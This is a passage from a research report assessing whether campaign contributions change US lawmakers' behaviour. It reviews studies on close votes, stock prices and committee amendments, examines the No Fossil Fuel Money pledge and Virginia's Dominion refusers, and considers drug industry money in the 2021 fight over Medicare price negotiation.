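Party leaders could produce the surplus of narrow wins without any vote buying, because they decide which bills reach the floor, count votes beforehand and press their own members when they are a few votes short. Matter and colleagues accept that postponed bills or trades between lawmakers could also produce it, so they rest their case on the pattern of contributions, which in their model only vote buying explains. This is the weak point, because contribution records don't identify a bill and the study matches them to votes by date alone. It counts a bank's contribution towards a farm bill if the House voted on the bill that month. Bills that the majority party narrowly passes may also coincide with heavy fundraising for other reasons. Votes held in the same week share almost all of the same daily contribution totals, so the study has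 far fewer independent observations than the number of votes implies. The results suggest that money helps some contested bills pass, but they can't identify the bills or the donors.

### What investors expect

If contributions buy favours, a company should become more valuable when a candidate it supported wins. Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch tested this in *Quid Pro Quo?* (2020), which they describe in a brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. From data on nearly 3,000 companies and nearly 19,000 elections over more than three decades, they picked out very close races in which a company had given to only one of the two candidates. Luck largely decides such races, so companies that backed the winner should otherwise resemble those that backed the loser.

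Share prices moved almost identically in the two groups. This held for large and small companies, for Senate and governors' races, and before and after the 2010 court decisions that freed outside spending. A second test compared share prices with changing betting-market odds during Senate campaigns, and the result was nearly the same.

These tests were precise enough to rule out a gain of more than 0.3 per cent of a company's value. For a company worth $100 billion, that leaves room for a gain of up to $300 million, while a PAC can give a candidate only $10,000 per election cycle. Fowler and colleagues acknowledge that giving could still be worthwhile for the firm, although not for the executives who fund the PAC with their own money. The tests also measure only the value of having supported a winner before the election. That value may be small even if contributions work, because a company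 that backed the loser can start giving to the winner right after the election. The committee studies found that business donors readily change recipients when power changes hands.

*Valuing Changes in Political Networks* (Akey 2013) found something very different. After close special elections, which fill seats vacated between regular elections, shares in companies that gave to the winner outperformed shares in companies that gave to the loser by 1.7 to 6.8 per cent. Special elections happen on irregular dates, so other news is less likely to affect share prices at the same time. But they are also rare, and it is hard to believe that one new member of Congress adds $170 million to the value of a $10 billion company. The much larger study deserves more weight. *Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Contributions* supports that study's result, finding that major rulings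 on what companies could give had no apparent effect on the share prices of the companies concerned.

### Influence before the vote

Overby (2014), who reported on the question for NPR, was not very surprised by the failure to link money with floor votes, because so much of a bill is settled before it reaches the floor.

*Buying Time* (Hall and Wayman, 1990) was the first paper to emphasise the idea that contributions affect how much lawmakers do for a group in committee, such as attending meetings, offering amendments and bargaining, more than how they vote. In its data from three House committees, contributions were associated with greater involvement by members. Members also responded more to organised businesses in their districts than to unorganised voters, even when the voters cared strongly about the issue.

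Selection could also explain a link between contributions and lawmakers' effort, because a group may give to members it expects to be active. Enns, Kelly and colleagues (2016), in *The Power of Economic Interests and the Congressional Economic Policy Agenda*, argue that lawmakers must first talk about the problems organised interests care about to attract their support. If so, the hope of money shapes what Congress discusses, even if the money comes later or not at all.

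The most detailed evidence on committees comes from the 2009 health reform. *Buying Amendments?* (McKay, 2019) uses the written comments that nearly 900 interest groups sent to the Senate Finance Committee as it drafted part of what became the Affordable Care Act. McKay compared these requests with the text senators proposed, partly by using plagiarism-detection software. The figures below come from the University of Exeter's *New research shows “stunning influence” of health lobbyists over US politicians*, which summarises her later book on the same material.

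When a group contributed to a senator, the estimated probability that the senator would offer an amendment the group wanted rose from 7 to 26 per cent. If the group or its lobbyists hosted a fundraiser for the senator, the odds were at least three and a half times as high. Groups that gave to committee members had about 41 per cent of their preferences met in the chairman's draft of the bill, compared with 22 per cent for groups that did not give.

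Contributors may have been better organised, or may have picked senators who already liked their ideas. The second explanation is less satisfying because the link with money was stronger where the senators had shown no strong preference, and weaker in floor debates and votes, which the public could follow. In *What do campaign contributions buy?*, McKay also found that health care lobbyists gave their own money disproportionately to members of the committees drafting the law, and at the time of the drafting. Lobbyists who only wanted to support existing allies would have had less reason to give at that time.

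Amendments do not always become law, and most of the favourable phrases that McKay traced never entered the bill. Offering an amendment that will fail is an easy way to thank a donor. A sceptical review for the Independent Institute, another think tank that favours free markets, adds that the lawmakers most willing to be lobbied have the least power over policy. McKay's data partly support this, since members of the more prestigious committees spent less time with lobbyists. The figures for the chairman's draft are harder to dismiss, because that text was the starting point for the committee's work.

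### The donor's party

Nearly all of these studies test whether a gift to a particular lawmaker changes what that lawmaker does. Selling (2023), in *Either with Us or Against Us*, argues that the individual lawmaker is the wrong unit of analysis for a Congress in which two disciplined parties compete for control, because each party cares whether a company's money gives it an advantage over the other.

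Selling paired 5,578 positions that companies had taken on 745 bills with the votes of representatives and senators. Lawmakers were more likely to side with a company if its donations favoured their party, even if the company had given them nothing personally. Gifts to the individual lawmaker had a smaller effect. Lawmakers in the opposing party were less likely to side with the company, by almost as much as those in the favoured party were more likely to. Partisan giving therefore gained companies few votes overall, which may be one reason companies show so little return on their contributions.

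This could still be selection on a larger scale. A company that wants lower taxes may give to Republicans because Republicans already vote for lower taxes. But if Selling is right about the cause, an industry can still influence a single lawmaker who refuses its money, because it can help or hurt her party's chances of a majority and she votes with her party most of the time.

The studies mostly measure capped direct contributions, which are a small part of what companies spend on politics. Interest groups spent about $3 billion on lobbying in 1997–98, ten times what they gave through PACs. *The Political Power of Firms* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2025) also lists charitable giving, political connections, undisclosed spending, public advocacy and the mobilisation of employees as ways companies seek political influence. Companies that give more may also do more of these things, so an apparent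 effect of PAC money on votes may be the combined effect of all of them.

### When money matters most

The evidence best supports an effect of contributions when the benefit is narrow and few people are watching. McKay lists three requirements, which are that one legislator can deliver the favour, that it benefits the group privately, and that it attracts no bad publicity. Her health care results fit, as do the sugar votes and the higher success rate of single-subject studies in the 2003 survey. None of this evidence is experimental, and researchers may have studied industries like sugar because they already suspected them. Still, different methods point in the same direction, and the effect makes sense because a lawmaker loses no votes by giving a donor something voters don't notice.

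The case for closely contested votes is weaker. It rests largely on Matter and colleagues, whose model predicts that an industry will buy just enough votes for a majority. But after narrowly escaping defeat in 2013, the sugar industry won by 141 votes. Grier and colleagues suggest that it may have wanted a larger margin so that opponents couldn't win by persuading a few members to switch. If so, contributions may have influenced votes even where the result was lopsided.

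Technical complexity has the least evidence behind it. Lawmakers are plausibly easier to persuade on difficult subjects, but the technical questions in these studies, such as import quotas and clauses in a health bill, also got little attention and had concentrated benefits. No study has separated the effect of a subject's difficulty from that of the lack of attention to it.

These conditions rarely occur together. Close votes on major bills draw press coverage and party discipline, while technical exemptions seldom get a vote of their own. In AI policy, a floor fight over preemption of state laws would be highly visible, so party and public opinion should matter more than a few thousand dollars in contributions. Provisions that define which models a law covers, or that create an exemption from a reporting duty, are more like the amendments McKay studied, and contributions are more likely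 to influence them.

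## Did refusing fossil fuel money change what lawmakers did?

Nobody appears to have published a study comparing lawmakers' votes before and after they pledged to refuse fossil fuel money. The indirect evidence suggests that the pledges changed few climate votes in Congress. Oil and gas companies mostly give to lawmakers who already vote their way, and even a large rise in money from polluting companies seems to win them only about one more vote in a hundred. Most members of Congress who signed were Democrats who already seldom sided with the industry. Virginia offers a better test because dozens of legislators there refuse money from the electric utility they regulate, but a rival donor has funded many of their campaigns, which could also affect their votes.

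### Votes that attract money

Lawmakers who receive more oil money vote against environmental measures more often. *Another avenue of action* (Ard, 2017) found that, over a 20-year period, each extra $10,000 from industries opposed to climate policy was associated with lower odds of a pro-environment vote, even after adjusting for the representative's district and growing polarisation. As with other industries, this could be because donors choose lawmakers who already vote their way.

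Goldberg, Marlon and colleagues (2020), in *Oil and gas companies invest in legislators that vote against the environment*, tried to find out whether the money or the votes came first. They matched oil and gas contributions from 1990 to 2018 with the scores that the League of Conservation Voters (LCV), an environmental group, gives members of Congress for their votes. A score of 100 means a member always voted the group's way. For each of 14 pairs of consecutive elections, they estimated whether a member's score predicted contributions in the next cycle, controlling for current contributions, and whether contributions predicted the next score, controlling for the current score.

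Lower scores predicted more money in 13 of the 14 pairs. On average, a score 10 points lower predicted an extra $1,700 in the next cycle, and the largest figure was $5,400, for 2016. Money predicted lower scores in only two pairs, and the average effect was only about a tenth of a point for every $10,000.

The analysis is good evidence that the industry rewards lawmakers who vote its way, but it is a weak test of whether contributions also change votes. Most members' scores barely change between elections, so there is little change for contributions to explain. The analysis relates contributions in one cycle to votes in the next, so it would miss a 2015 contribution that affected a 2016 vote. It also included only contributions and scores, so it may have counted lasting differences between Republicans and Democrats as rewards for particular votes.

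### What happens when a colleague loses

Gao and Huang (2023), in *Corporate Capture of Congress in Carbon Politics*, studied 37,443 votes by members of Congress from 2011 to 2021 on 126 climate bills whose results fell within 10 points of the threshold for passing. They calculated each lawmaker's "carbon dependency", the average share of reported US emissions that came from the companies whose PACs had funded the lawmaker in the past five years, giving more weight to bigger donors.

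For the same lawmaker over time, a rise of one standard deviation in carbon dependency, roughly the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican, was associated with a rise of 1.1 percentage points in the chance of a climate-sceptic vote. Party mattered far more. Republicans took the climate-sceptic side 93.2 per cent of the time, and Democrats 3.0 per cent.

As in the sugar study, a lawmaker's reasons for voting may have changed along with her donations, for example because a company discovered shale gas in her district. Gao and Huang therefore looked for changes in donations that began with another member's defeat. When a House member narrowly loses re-election, the companies that backed her tend to give to her party colleagues from the same state instead. A colleague who relied less on polluters than the defeated member did will now get more money from them, while a colleague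 who relied on them more will get a larger share from cleaner companies. Colleagues of members who narrowly won should see no such change, so they provide a comparison.

The sample contained 319 colleagues and 28 House races with margins of 2.5 points or less. After a narrow defeat, the colleagues who stood to gain polluters' money became more likely to cast climate-sceptic votes, by 0.9 to 1.2 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure to the change. Gao and Huang found no effect when they repeated the analysis as if the races had happened two years earlier, which suggests that these colleagues' votes were not already diverging from those of the others.

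This is the best evidence that money from polluting companies changes climate votes, but it rests on only 28 races. The estimate is also oddly large. One standard deviation of exposure raised colleagues' carbon dependency by only about a third of a standard deviation. If the donations caused all of the change in votes, a full standard deviation of carbon dependency would change votes by about three points, nearly three times the estimate from comparing lawmakers with themselves over time. Narrow defeats may also affect colleagues in other ways, for example by opening a seat on an energy committee.

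Gao and Huang point out that 13.5 per cent of the contested bills had margins of 1.1 points or less, so money could decide some of them. But reversing those results would require every lawmaker's carbon dependency to change by a standard deviation at once, and a pledge signed by one party's left wing doesn't produce a change that broad.

The two studies are compatible, because an industry can give mainly to lawmakers who already support it and, by doing so, make their support slightly more reliable. Goldberg and colleagues found that lawmakers' votes had a strong effect on the money they received, while the money had a weak effect on their votes. Gao and Huang also found that money had a small effect on votes. The first study used oil and gas money and broad environmental scores, while the second used PAC money from all large emitters and close votes on climate.

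Local industry also affects votes, and a member who refuses oil money still represents the refineries in the district and their workers. According to *Who Governs Climate Change?* (2025), representatives were less likely to support the American Clean Energy and Security Act, a 2009 bill to cap emissions, if their districts had more carbon-intensive companies, and more likely to support it if their districts had more clean technology companies.

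### What signers promise

Two environmental groups, Oil Change Action and Climate Hawks Vote, launched the No Fossil Fuel Money pledge in 2017. They challenged candidates to sign it at the California Democratic Party's convention, according to the No Fossil Fuel Money Coalition's *History of the Pledge*. Signers promise to refuse contributions of more than $200 from the PACs, lobbyists and senior executives of companies whose main business is oil, gas or coal.

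The coalition's *The No Fossil Fuel Money Pledge* covers trade associations such as the American Petroleum Institute, as well as board members, registered lobbyists and "named executive officers", who are usually the chief executive, the chief financial officer and the next three highest earners. It deliberately leaves out union PACs and most employees, so a vice-president outside the top five can still give a signer the legal maximum. Federal campaigns have to name donors who give more than $200, so outsiders can check whether a signer has kept the pledge.

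Electric utilities are harder to classify. A utility counts as a fossil fuel company if more than half of its power or revenue comes from fossil fuels, or if it is helping to fund projects such as new interstate gas pipelines. Hiar and Sobczyk (2019) reported in *Opposition to fossil fuel cash splits Democrats* that the coalition's list of more than 170 companies ruled out money even from NextEra Energy, which calls itself the world's largest generator of wind and solar power. Senator Chris Murphy, who already refused money from drug and gun makers, told them that energy was a "fantastic muddle of companies" that do both good and bad things.

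The coalition does not actively monitor donations, but it investigates reported violations and removes politicians from its list if they don't return the money within a week. The coalition's history mentions a 2020 presidential candidate who broke the pledge and signed again only after repeated pressure at town halls. The description fits Beto O'Rourke, whom E&E News had listed as a signer in 2018. He accepted donations from fossil fuel executives in his Senate campaign that year and signed in May 2019 after weeks of criticism, according to The Texas Tribune's *Beto O'Rourke signs "No Fossil Fuel Money Pledge" after weeks of pressure* (2019).

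More than 5,400 politicians had signed the pledge as the 2026 election cycle began. Far fewer hold office, because the coalition treats a signature as a commitment for life and keeps candidates on its list after they lose. In January 2019, Hiar and Sobczyk counted 41 members of Congress among the signers, none of them Republicans. Five were senators: Dianne Feinstein, Ed Markey, Jeff Merkley, Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren. The other 36, about 15 per cent of House Democrats, included Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Ilhan Omar and Ayanna Pressley.

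Signers could still own shares in the companies whose donations they refused. In 2018 E&E News reviewed the finances of the 15 sitting members who had signed by then and found that they had generally kept their promise about donations, but many had money in coal, oil or gas companies, usually through broad investment funds. Representative Ro Khanna had the largest ties, through his wife, who held investments worth millions of dollars in hundreds of companies, including Chevron and ExxonMobil. Such holdings could give a lawmaker a reason to protect the industry, but they do not seem to have restrained Khanna, who had just joined Representative Barbara Lee in asking California's governor to block new fossil fuel projects.

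### The Democratic Party's two-month ban

The Democratic National Committee (DNC), which runs the national party, voted in June 2018 to stop taking money from the fossil fuel industry's corporate PACs. In August its executive committee voted 30 to 2 for a resolution welcoming energy workers' donations, whether made individually or through "their unions' or employers' political action committees", which include the corporate PACs covered by the June ban.

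The party's chairman, Tom Perez, said that unions saw the ban as an attack on workers. But The Intercept's *DNC Pretends Respect for Workers Requires It to Take Corporate PAC Money* (2018) pointed out that the ban had never applied to unions or to workers' own donations. The only donations that the ban had stopped and the resolution now welcomed were those from corporate PACs. Christine Pelosi, the activist who had proposed the ban, tried to amend the resolution and lost by 28 votes to 4, according to the Sierra Club's *When Fossil Fuel Money Talks, the DNC Listens*.

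A DNC spokesperson denied that this was a reversal and said the committee had taken no fossil fuel PAC money since June. Energy and natural resources companies gave the DNC $2.6 million in the 2016 cycle. The ban was too short to measurably affect policy, but the episode shows how easily a party can abandon a promise that only its own officials enforce.

### The missing before-and-after study

The coalition's *Why The Pledge Matters* credits signers with passing "bold and historic climate laws". That may be true, but it isn't evidence that the pledge mattered, because most signers wanted such laws before they signed.

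A proper test would take lawmakers who signed the pledge while in office and compare their climate votes before and after signing. It would then subtract the change over the same period among similar lawmakers who did not sign, because a new president or a different set of bills can change how everyone votes. For example, if signers went from 94 to 97 per cent pro-climate votes while similar Democrats who did not sign went from 92 to 94, the estimated effect would be one percentage point. This method, called difference-in-differences, needs only public records.

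A before-and-after comparison of signers' votes has very little data to work with. Nineteen of the representatives first elected in 2018 had already signed the pledge (Johnson 2018, *19 No Fossil Fuel Money Freshmen Join U.S. Congress*). They had no earlier House votes, so the comparison could include at most about 17 of the 36 House signers in January 2019. The House cast about 14 of Gao and Huang's contested climate votes in each two-year Congress, which gives 17 members roughly 230 votes in total. At the average Democratic rate of 3 per cent, about seven of those would be climate-sceptic. Even if the pledge halved that number, we couldn't distinguish the drop from chance.

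Even seven is probably too high, because signers tended to be on the greener side of the party. A Democrat who already votes against the industry 97 per cent of the time can improve by three points at most, so including later signers would enlarge the sample without making a larger improvement possible.

Members also choose when to sign, and one who has just become more worried about the climate might sign and change her votes for the same reason. Hiar and Sobczyk found that, apart from newcomers, most House signers were incumbents whose challengers had also signed, and that Senator Feinstein made the promise after her Democratic rival did. Since an incumbent does not choose her challenger, it could help to compare incumbents whose challengers signed with similar incumbents whose challengers did not. But a challenge from the left may change an incumbent's votes even if she never signs.

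If contributions mainly affect work in committee, then amendments, cosponsorships and questions at hearings would be better evidence of their influence than roll-call votes. They also vary much more among Democrats than votes do. But the Democrats with the most control over that work had mostly not signed the pledge. Frank Pallone, who chaired the House committee responsible for energy and climate, said that banning his members from taking fossil fuel money went "too far". He had received about $33,000 from oil and gas donors and over $137,000 from electric utilities in the previous two years. Joe Manchin, the senior Democrat on the Senate energy committee, had accepted more than $133,000 from oil and gas and said that it did not influence him "one iota".

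Pledges could also work by changing who gets elected. The coalition says that in hundreds of elections a challenger who signed beat an incumbent who had not. A before-and-after study would miss this effect. But it is hard to tell whether the pledge helped these challengers win, because the coalition does not say how many signers lost, and a district that elects a signer may have moved left for other reasons.

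### Refusing Dominion's money in Virginia

The coalition's *Congressional Signers* lists Representative Don Beyer of Virginia, with a note that some Virginians signed a different pledge, to refuse money from Dominion Energy. Dominion has an electricity monopoly over much of the state, and Virginia doesn't limit how much companies can give legislators. Dominion had been the state's largest corporate donor for decades, and in 2018 it gave to 121 of the 140 members of the legislature, according to *Utility Regulation Donations Divide Legislature* (2023) by the Virginia Public Access Project (VPAP), which tracks political money in the state.

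Nearly 60 candidates for the House of Delegates, most of them Democrats, signed the pledge in 2017, according to VPAP. At least 14 candidates who had promised to refuse Dominion's money won that November, according to *How Dominion Energy, Fracked Gas Giant, Lost Big in Virginia Election* (Pomerantz, 2017). The following year Michael Bills, a wealthy Virginian, founded Clean Virginia to oppose the company. The group calls for tougher oversight of utilities and gives large donations to candidates on the condition that they refuse utility money.

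A signer of the national pledge gives up money, but a Virginia candidate who refuses Dominion's money can replace it with Clean Virginia's and may even come out ahead. According to Jarvis, who covers Virginia politics, Clean Virginia gave Democrats nearly $20 million between 2018 and 2025, while Dominion gave them nearly $18 million and gave Republicans another $15 million. By January 2023, about 130 of the 140 legislators had taken money from one of the two donors but not the other. After that year's elections, 58 members refused Dominion's contributions, according to Clean Virginia's *Record number of incoming legislators refuse contributions from Dominion Energy* (2023).

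Clean Virginia also punishes defectors. When Hala Ayala, a candidate for lieutenant governor, accepted Dominion money late in the 2021 primary, the group spent $125,000 on ads against her. She won the nomination but lost the general election. Only three Democrats had defected before 2025, and Jarvis found that none of them still held elected office. Three more defected in the summer of 2025 and received a total of $230,000 from Dominion. One of them, David Reid, said he had become uncomfortable with letting "one lobbying group" decide his relations with others.

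### What happened to Virginia's utility law

The first legislature with the new refusers did not obviously turn against Dominion. In 2018 it passed the Grid Transformation and Security Act, which the company supported. The law ended a freeze on Dominion's base rates but let the company put excess profits into grid and renewable energy projects instead of returning them to customers.

Candidates who refused Dominion's money won nearly 50 seats in the 2019 elections, according to Clean Virginia's count in Graham's *Clean Virginia touts success of candidates refusing Dominion Energy money*. Democrats took control of both chambers in the same elections. In 2020 the legislature passed the Virginia Clean Economy Act, which requires Dominion to supply carbon-free electricity by 2045. The act also helped Dominion by making it easier to charge customers for a large offshore wind project. In 2020 and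 2021 the House passed bills giving regulators more power to cut Dominion's rates, but a Senate committee killed them.

Regulators got some of that power in 2023, when a divided legislature and a Republican governor agreed on a law that made reviews of Dominion's rates more frequent and gave regulators more freedom to lower them. In June 2026 Governor Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat who does not take Dominion's money, signed bills to reduce energy costs, protect households from the cost of supplying data centres and rejoin a regional carbon market, according to ARLnow's *Governor Spanberger Signs Legislation to Address High Energy Costs & Rejoin RGGI* (2026). Clean Virginia's main demand, a ban on political donations from utilities, failed every year up to 2025, and Dominion was still donating freely in 2026.

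Utility law therefore moved somewhat against Dominion as the number of refusers grew, but other factors could also explain the shift. Democrats gained power in 2019 and generally want more climate regulation whoever funds them. Electricity bills rose, which gave both parties a reason to look tough on the company, and data centres were increasing demand for power. The refusers had often criticised Dominion before they refused its money. Clean Virginia's own donations may also have influenced them. If a legislator votes for stricter oversight after switching from Dominion's money to Clean Virginia's, nobody can tell whether refusing the first or accepting the second affected her vote.

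The timing is also weak evidence that the pledge mattered. The clean energy law followed a change of party control, and the 2023 law came before the election that raised the number of refusers to 58. The bills that died in the Senate committee are more informative, because they suggest that a large bloc of refusers in one chamber could not get a rate law enacted while a few senators in the other could block it.

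Virginia offers a test that Congress can't, because legislators there have switched donors in both directions. Green (2025) found eight Republicans seeking re-election who had stopped taking Dominion's money, four of whom now took Clean Virginia's. A researcher could compare how each of these Republicans, and each of the Democrats who defected, voted on utility bills under different donors, with party held constant. These bills also divide the parties internally, so there should be more variation to explain than on federal climate votes. Nobody seems to have published this comparison. It would still need to show that legislators' votes changed after their donors did, because those who have already turned against Dominion are more likely to stop taking its money.

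Donations matter beyond the legislature in Virginia because it is one of only two states where legislators elect the utility regulators, according to *Dominion Energy loses some of its legislative champions in Virginia primaries*, from the Energy and Policy Institute, a watchdog critical of utilities. Those regulators are now deciding whether NextEra may buy Dominion for $67 billion. Lawmakers whose top donor is Dominion picked two of the three regulators, according to *Dominion is top donor to lawmakers who picked the judges deciding its merger* (Green, 2026). The House Speaker, Don Scott, has accepted nearly $4 million from the company. In remarks that the blogger lowkell (2026) reposted in *Ivy Main*, Scott says that anyone who can't "take their money, eat their food and tell them no" should go home. The legislators who refuse Dominion's money have no vote on the merger, and they cannot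 choose the regulators on their own unless they become a majority.

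## Did refusing drug company money change what lawmakers did?

There is no good evidence that refusing the money changed what lawmakers did. Senator Cory Booker, the best-known lawmaker to refuse it, changed his position on drug imports four months before he stopped taking the industry's money. Bernie Sanders had already been fighting high drug prices for two decades when he launched the main pledge. In 2022 Congress let Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, negotiate drug prices, and some of the Democrats who voted for the law were among the largest recipients of the industry's money.

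### Booker moved first and refused later

On 11 January 2017, the Senate voted 52 to 46 against an amendment from Sanders and Amy Klobuchar on importing cheaper medicines from Canada. The vote was largely symbolic because the amendment was to a budget resolution, which does not become law. Thirteen Democrats voted no, and activists mainly criticized Booker, who represents New Jersey. According to Roll Call's *Progressives Outraged Over Booker, Democrats’ Vote on Prescription Drugs From Canada* (2017), he and some of the others were among the top recipients of drug industry money. Booker replied that he supported imports, but that this amendment did not ensure foreign drugs met American safety standards.

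On 28 February, Booker joined Sanders and Bob Casey in introducing a bill to allow prescription drug imports. It would have let pharmacies, wholesalers and individuals buy from licensed Canadian sellers and, after two years, let the government add other rich countries with comparable standards. It also required the Food and Drug Administration to certify foreign sellers, according to a release from Sanders's Senate office, *Affordable and Safe Prescription Drug Importation Act Introduced*.

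Booker announced the refusal on 30 June, when a radio interviewer asked about his donations from drug companies. He said he had "put a pause" on them "because it arouses so much criticism", according to The Intercept's *Cory Booker Will “Pause” Fundraising from Big Pharma*.

Supporters of pledges argue that taking industry money obliges lawmakers to the industry, and that refusing it removes the obligation. Booker's case doesn't support this, because a refusal in June can't have caused a change of position in February. Public criticism began within hours of the January vote, so it could have caused both the change and the refusal. Booker said he changed position because of the safety rules, and the February bill did contain the kind of protection he had asked for. Casey, Maria Cantwell and Martin Heinrich had also voted no in January, and all three sponsored the bill. This gives his explanation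 some support, although activists were pressing all 13 Democrats who had voted no.

Nothing Booker said suggests that he decided in February to do without the industry's money and waited until June to announce it, though that is possible. The pause may still have made it harder for him to go back to voting with drug companies. But he had already put his name to the import bill, which made going back awkward anyway, so the effect of the pause would be hard to separate. He also set no terms or end date for the pause.

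### The 2019 pledge

Sanders proposed a formal version, the "No Health Insurance and Pharma Money" pledge, on 17 July 2019, while he was running for president. Its terms resemble those of the fossil fuel pledge. According to Bernie 2020's *Bernie Sanders to Make "No Health Insurance and Pharma Money" Pledge* (2019), candidates and party committees had to refuse to "knowingly accept" more than $200 from the PACs, lobbyists or top executives of health insurance or drug companies. Ordinary employees could still give.

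The word "knowingly" mattered because campaigns learn a donor's job from what the donor writes on a form. Minutes before Sanders announced the pledge, ABC News reported that his campaign had taken three donations from pharmaceutical executives, according to VTDigger (2019). By the next day, CNN had found at least six donations that broke the terms. One donor, who called herself a medical director at Pfizer, was a vice-president there and had given more than $200 five times. Another had given $1,000 as a "researcher" and was an executive director at EMD Serono. The campaign promised to return the money, and also said it would pass donations that broke the pledge to groups working on health care costs, according to KPAX's *Bernie Sanders to return donations that violate pledge* (2019). A spokeswoman noted that the campaign had received two million donations in all.

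Sanders asked every Democratic candidate to join him. KFF Health News' press round-up, *Sanders Calls On Candidates To Reject Donations From Health Industry* (2019), names no candidate who did and includes a report that Joe Biden's campaign pushed back. Pete Buttigieg refused, according to a statement from Sanders's campaign, and KFF Health News later fact-checked what the statement said about donations. Kamala Harris's campaign had returned $2,700 to one drug company executive that March but kept gifts from several others, and The Intercept (2019) could not establish why the campaign treated them differently.

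The pledge would have cost the candidates little. Together, the Democrats running for president had raised less than $600,000 from the health insurance and drug industries, a tiny fraction of their funds, according to Common Dreams (2019). Refusing so little money might impress voters, but it could hardly free a candidate from financial dependence on the industry. The pledge seems to have ended with Sanders's campaign. Biden won the nomination and, as president, signed the price negotiation law that the industry had fought for years.

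No published study seems to have examined whether politicians who refused drug money voted differently afterwards. Researchers could compare how fossil fuel signers voted before and after their pledge, but there are almost no documented drug money signers to study. Sanders is the only clear case, and he was already taking Vermonters to Canada to buy cheaper medicine in 1999, so the pledge didn't change how he voted.

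### How three Democrats blocked price negotiation

For years, the law barred Medicare from negotiating with drug companies. In 2019 the House passed H.R. 3, a bill to change that, with two Republican votes, but the Republican Senate ignored it. The bill would have required the government to negotiate the prices of at least 25 expensive drugs, rising to at least 50 a year later, and extended those prices to people with private insurance. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of legislation, expected it to reduce Medicare's drug spending by $456 billion over ten years.

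By 2021 Democrats controlled both chambers and the White House, and party leaders put nearly identical provisions into President Biden's $3.5 trillion spending package. Ten House Democrats had already sent a letter in May, organised by Scott Peters of California and Jake Auchincloss of Massachusetts, asking for health bills with support from both parties and the private sector. The Democratic majority was small enough for the ten to defeat the plan.

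On 15 September, Peters, Kurt Schrader of Oregon and Kathleen Rice of New York voted with the Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and the plan failed there on a 29 to 29 tie. The Ways and Means Committee approved similar language the same day, with Stephanie Murphy of Florida the only Democrat against, according to Daily Kos' *Why Renegade Democrats Are Choosing Big Pharma Over Biden*. The plan could still go forward, but the party could not pass it on the floor without some of the Democrats who had just opposed it.

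All three committee defectors had voted for H.R. 3 in 2019, according to The Lever. Schrader told Oregon Public Broadcasting that he still favoured negotiation and was working with Peters on another bill that the Senate might pass. He said he had backed H.R. 3 before but "it did not work", because the Senate never took it up. *Oregon Congressman Kurt Schrader defends vote against drug-pricing plan* (Stites, 2021) also reports that, when accused of being influenced by donations, he replied that drug companies hoping to buy his vote were "getting a bad deal".

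Negotiation became law the following August as part of the Inflation Reduction Act. Every Democrat in Congress voted for it, including the three committee defectors, and no Republican did. But the law was much narrower than H.R. 3. It covered ten drugs in the first round, applied only to Medicare, and barred the government from selecting most pills until seven years after approval. Drug money, if it had any effect, may have influenced these details more than the final vote. McKay similarly found stronger signs of influence in committee amendments than in floor votes. The narrower terms also suited Democrats who sincerely worried about research, and we can't tell from the public record how much each motive mattered.

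### Drug money or drug jobs

The ten Democrats who signed the May letter had received an average of $93,275 from the pharmaceutical and health products industry in the 2020 election cycle, compared with $37,788 for the average House Democrat, according to Sludge's *Dems Signaling Opposition to Pelosi’s Drug Pricing Bill* (2021). Party can't explain the gap, since both figures cover only Democrats. But the first figure is an average of only ten people, and industries tend to give more to members with useful committee seats. *Lobbying Expenditures and Campaign Contributions by the Pharmaceutical and Health Product Industry*, which covers 1999 to 2018, found that the industry's federal contributions went mainly to presidential candidates and to senior members of the committees that draft health bills.

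Individual cases fit the money explanation less well. The dollar figures in the table are total gifts from drug companies and their lobbying groups in the first half of 2021, as reported in KFF Health News' *Pharma Campaign Cash Delivered to Key Lawmakers With Surgical Precision* (2021). The other descriptions come from Stites, Common Dreams (2021) and a Reuters analysis in Lincoln Daily News (2021).

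| Democrat | Drug industry money | Home | Position in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rep. Scott Peters | $63,900, the most in Congress | San Diego area, with several drug companies | Voted against the plan in committee |
| Rep. Kurt Schrader | Large donations, including from Pfizer | Oregon | Voted against the plan in committee |
| Rep. Kathleen Rice | Little compared with Peters and Schrader | New York | Voted against the plan in committee |
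| Sen. Robert Menendez | $49,300, the most in the Senate | New Jersey, with several company headquarters | Opposed H.R. 3 |
| Sen. Kyrsten Sinema | $8,000, after $108,500 in 2019–20 | Arizona | Opposed H.R. 3 |
| Sen. Catherine Cortez Masto | $46,000 | Nevada | Supported negotiation |
| Rep. Frank Pallone | Among the top recipients | New Jersey | Voted for H.R. 3 |

Rice opposed the negotiation plan though he had taken little drug company money, while Cortez Masto and Pallone supported it after taking a great deal. Menendez and Pallone, both from New Jersey, took large sums from the industry but were on opposite sides. Pallone had called a ban on fossil fuel money excessive. He chaired the committee that held the vote, and his duty to his party to get the plan through may have mattered more to him than donors or local employers.

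Estimates of drug industry donations also depend on which dates and donors they include. KFF Health News put Sinema's drug money at $8,000 for the first half of 2021, while Reuters, using data from the research group OpenSecrets, put it at about $466,000 through September. The Reuters figure covers three more months and a wider industry that includes medical products, and OpenSecrets also counts donations from individuals who work in an industry. A pledge to refuse only drug companies' PAC money might therefore have cost Sinema a small part of her donations from the industry.

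Peters's case shows the timing problem best. Drug companies gave him $19,500 in the first half of 2019, the year he voted for H.R. 3, and more than three times as much in the first half of 2021. The Lever reported that donations to him surged after he published the letter. This looks like the pattern in oil and gas, where donations mostly followed the votes, although the companies may also have been paying to keep him on their side until September.

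Peters's spokesperson said that he opposed the bill because he wanted to protect jobs and innovation in the drug industry. That is plausible for a member from San Diego, and the companies would still have been in his district if he had pledged to refuse their money. That reason doesn't explain the position of Rice, whose constituents overwhelmingly supported negotiation, according to Common Dreams. It also doesn't explain Schrader's position very well, since his best-known tie to the industry was a grandfather who had been a top executive at Pfizer.

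Jobs alone can't explain why Peters changed his vote either, because San Diego had a drug industry in 2019 too. The larger change was that the bill could now become law. In 2019 a Democrat with doubts could safely support H.R. 3, knowing that the Senate would not pass it. Two years later the same vote could reduce the income of a local employer or a donor, so both had more reason to lobby against it. AIS Health's *Pharma Industry Spent Big to Block Drug Reform in 2021* quotes a lobbyist for reform, Shawn Gremminger, who doubted that the industry's lobbying was the only reason the centrists changed their minds. None of the four House defectors was on their party's list of most endangered members, so they were probably not desperate for campaign money.

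### Why the 82 per cent figure proves little

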